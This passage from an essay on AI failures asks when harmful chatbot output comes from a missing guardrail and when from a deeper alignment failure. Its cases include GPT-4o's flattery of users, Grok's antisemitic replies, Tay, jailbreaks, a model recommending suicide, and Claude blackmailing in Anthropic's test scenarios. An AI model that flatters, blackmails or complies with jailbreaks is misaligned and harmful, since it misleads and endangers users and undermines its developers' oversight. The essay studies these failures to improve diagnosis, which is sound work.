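The activations column has the fewest entries, although examining activations would help most with the difficult cases. OpenAI's researchers published their work on GPT-4o's persona features less than two months after the company withdrew the flattering version of GPT-4o. However, they applied their tools to models they had trained to misbehave, and did not report the withdrawn version's activations.

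GPT-4o is the clearest alignment failure in the table. It flattered users without being asked, across many subjects, and OpenAI traced the flattery to rewards in training. OpenAI edited the system prompt the day before it began to restore the older model, so outsiders can't tell how much each step reduced the flattery.

Grok 4's guardrail gap was more serious than Fable 5's, because Grok 4 answered questions that few users had disguised, while the Amazon researchers had to find a way past Fable 5's strict guardrails. Both models were responding to requests, and the public evidence doesn't suggest that either was inclined to cause harm on its own, though nobody appears to have examined Grok 4 for this at the time.

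Tay is hard to classify because its design combined both faults. Its ability to repeat users' words was a gap that Microsoft could have closed with a small software change, but any bigotry it learned from users was a fault it acquired after release.

Grok in July 2025 is still the most disputed case. Deleting the instructions seems to have ended the antisemitic output, which fits a missing guardrail, in the sense that the instructions had switched off refusals the bot would otherwise have made. The bot's unprompted insinuation about a Jewish surname fits that explanation less well. The surname Grok 4 later gave itself came from a web search, though it looks like the same fault returning.

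### Objections to the distinction

One objection is that every failure is ultimately a fault in the model, because a prompt can only draw out what the model has learned. There is good evidence for that premise. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) looked for harmful personas in four open models. When they turned up a single persona feature in an aligned model, as many as 62 percent of its answers became misaligned. They then searched one million web documents for the text most closely connected with these features and found stories about villains and domination, which are in the training data of any model trained on a large part of the web.

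But the conclusion doesn't follow, because an alignment failure is a tendency, not an ability. Being able to play a murderer convincingly doesn't make an actor dangerous. The less prompting a model needs to produce harmful output, the stronger its tendency to do so. Two of Grok's instructions did not bring out harmful behavior in the ordinary GPT-4.1 but had a large effect on versions trained on insecure code, so the same prompt can reveal how different two models' tendencies are. This makes the distinction a matter of degree. The main fault lies with the prompt when the developer ordered a villain's monologue, and with the model when one appears in a conversation about soup, but no experiment can fix the exact point between these cases where the fault shifts.

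A model may also do exactly what its developer wants and still cause harm. Many people, including Steven Adler in his criticism of the GPT-4o update, call a model aligned if it has the goals its developer wants. By that standard, a chatbot that is offensive because its developer told it to be is aligned. Calling its failure a guardrail gap would also be misleading if the developer left the safeguard out on purpose. xAI deliberately kept the "politically incorrect" line in Grok 4's prompt. None of the five tests can detect that a company has chosen to accept a risk. If that choice is the problem, debugging won't help, and the remedy has to come from customers, regulators or courts.

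The two faults can also cause each other. The GPT-4o version without refusal training was not broadly malicious, but it tended to recommend suicide to vulnerable users who had not asked about it. Wang and colleagues think this probably came from training the model to answer everything, so leaving out one guardrail had apparently led to a new harmful behavior. Further training on harmless text written by people then made that behavior worse.

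In Anthropic's blackmail cases, a serious alignment failure also came from a kind of gap, in the training instead of in a filter. Kutasov and colleagues considered whether the training had accidentally rewarded such behavior, and concluded that it mostly had not. Claude's safety training had consisted largely of ordinary conversations, with very few examples of the model using tools or carrying out tasks. In situations the training didn't cover, the model fell back on what it had learned from the web, which includes a lot of science fiction about treacherous machines. It behaved much worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

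Some researchers don't use the distinction. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) lists compliance with a jailbreak among ten "alignment failures", along with deception and sycophancy. In the study, AI agents developed a training method for each one. The best methods reduced all ten, and the improvement carried over to a test the agents had not worked on and to larger models. If additional training can reduce both jailbreaks and deception, the choice of remedy may depend less on the type of fault than the distinction suggests.

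### Why the distinction is still useful

Chen and colleagues studied failures that researchers had already described and could measure with public tests. In the week after a launch, a developer usually has only some screenshots and a hypothesis when it must decide whether to edit a prompt, extend a classifier or withdraw the model. That decision depends heavily on whether the model lacks a guardrail or has a deeper alignment failure. Kutasov and colleagues use the same distinction to choose their methods. They consider it sensible to train directly on the relevant cases when the problem is narrow, such as a weakness to one particular jailbreak. They regard blackmail as a sign of a much broader failure, and think the same approach would probably stop the blackmail without fixing the underlying problem.

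Mistaking either problem for the other does harm. If xAI had responded to the South Africa replies by retraining Grok, it would have taken weeks or months to fix a fault that came from a few lines of text, and the replies would have continued in the meantime. If OpenAI had treated GPT-4o's flattery as a missing filter, it might have blocked the most embarrassing compliments while the model went on endorsing people's worst ideas in more measured language. The second mistake is worse because users would have stopped posting screenshots and the tests would have looked better, removing the evidence that the problem remained.

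The diagnosis also affects who needs a warning. A bad line in the prompt of Grok's public bot doesn't affect companies that build their own products on the model, but a learned fault is in the model they use. Their own prompts may even trigger it, as innocent instructions did in Dubiński and colleagues' experiments.

Good behavior after a repair doesn't show whether the original problem was a missing guardrail or a deeper alignment failure. In *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026), two models received identical alignment training but adopted different values because they had earlier been trained on different documents about how they were supposed to behave. Likewise, two faulty models given the same corrective examples can refuse the same requests but have different underlying dispositions.

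Developers can protect users before they finish the diagnosis by immediately adding a classifier or withdrawing a function. They can also keep a copy of the faulty system with its prompts and logs, and run the five tests on that copy with the new guardrail switched off. If they test only the patched product, the guardrail will block the answers they need to see.
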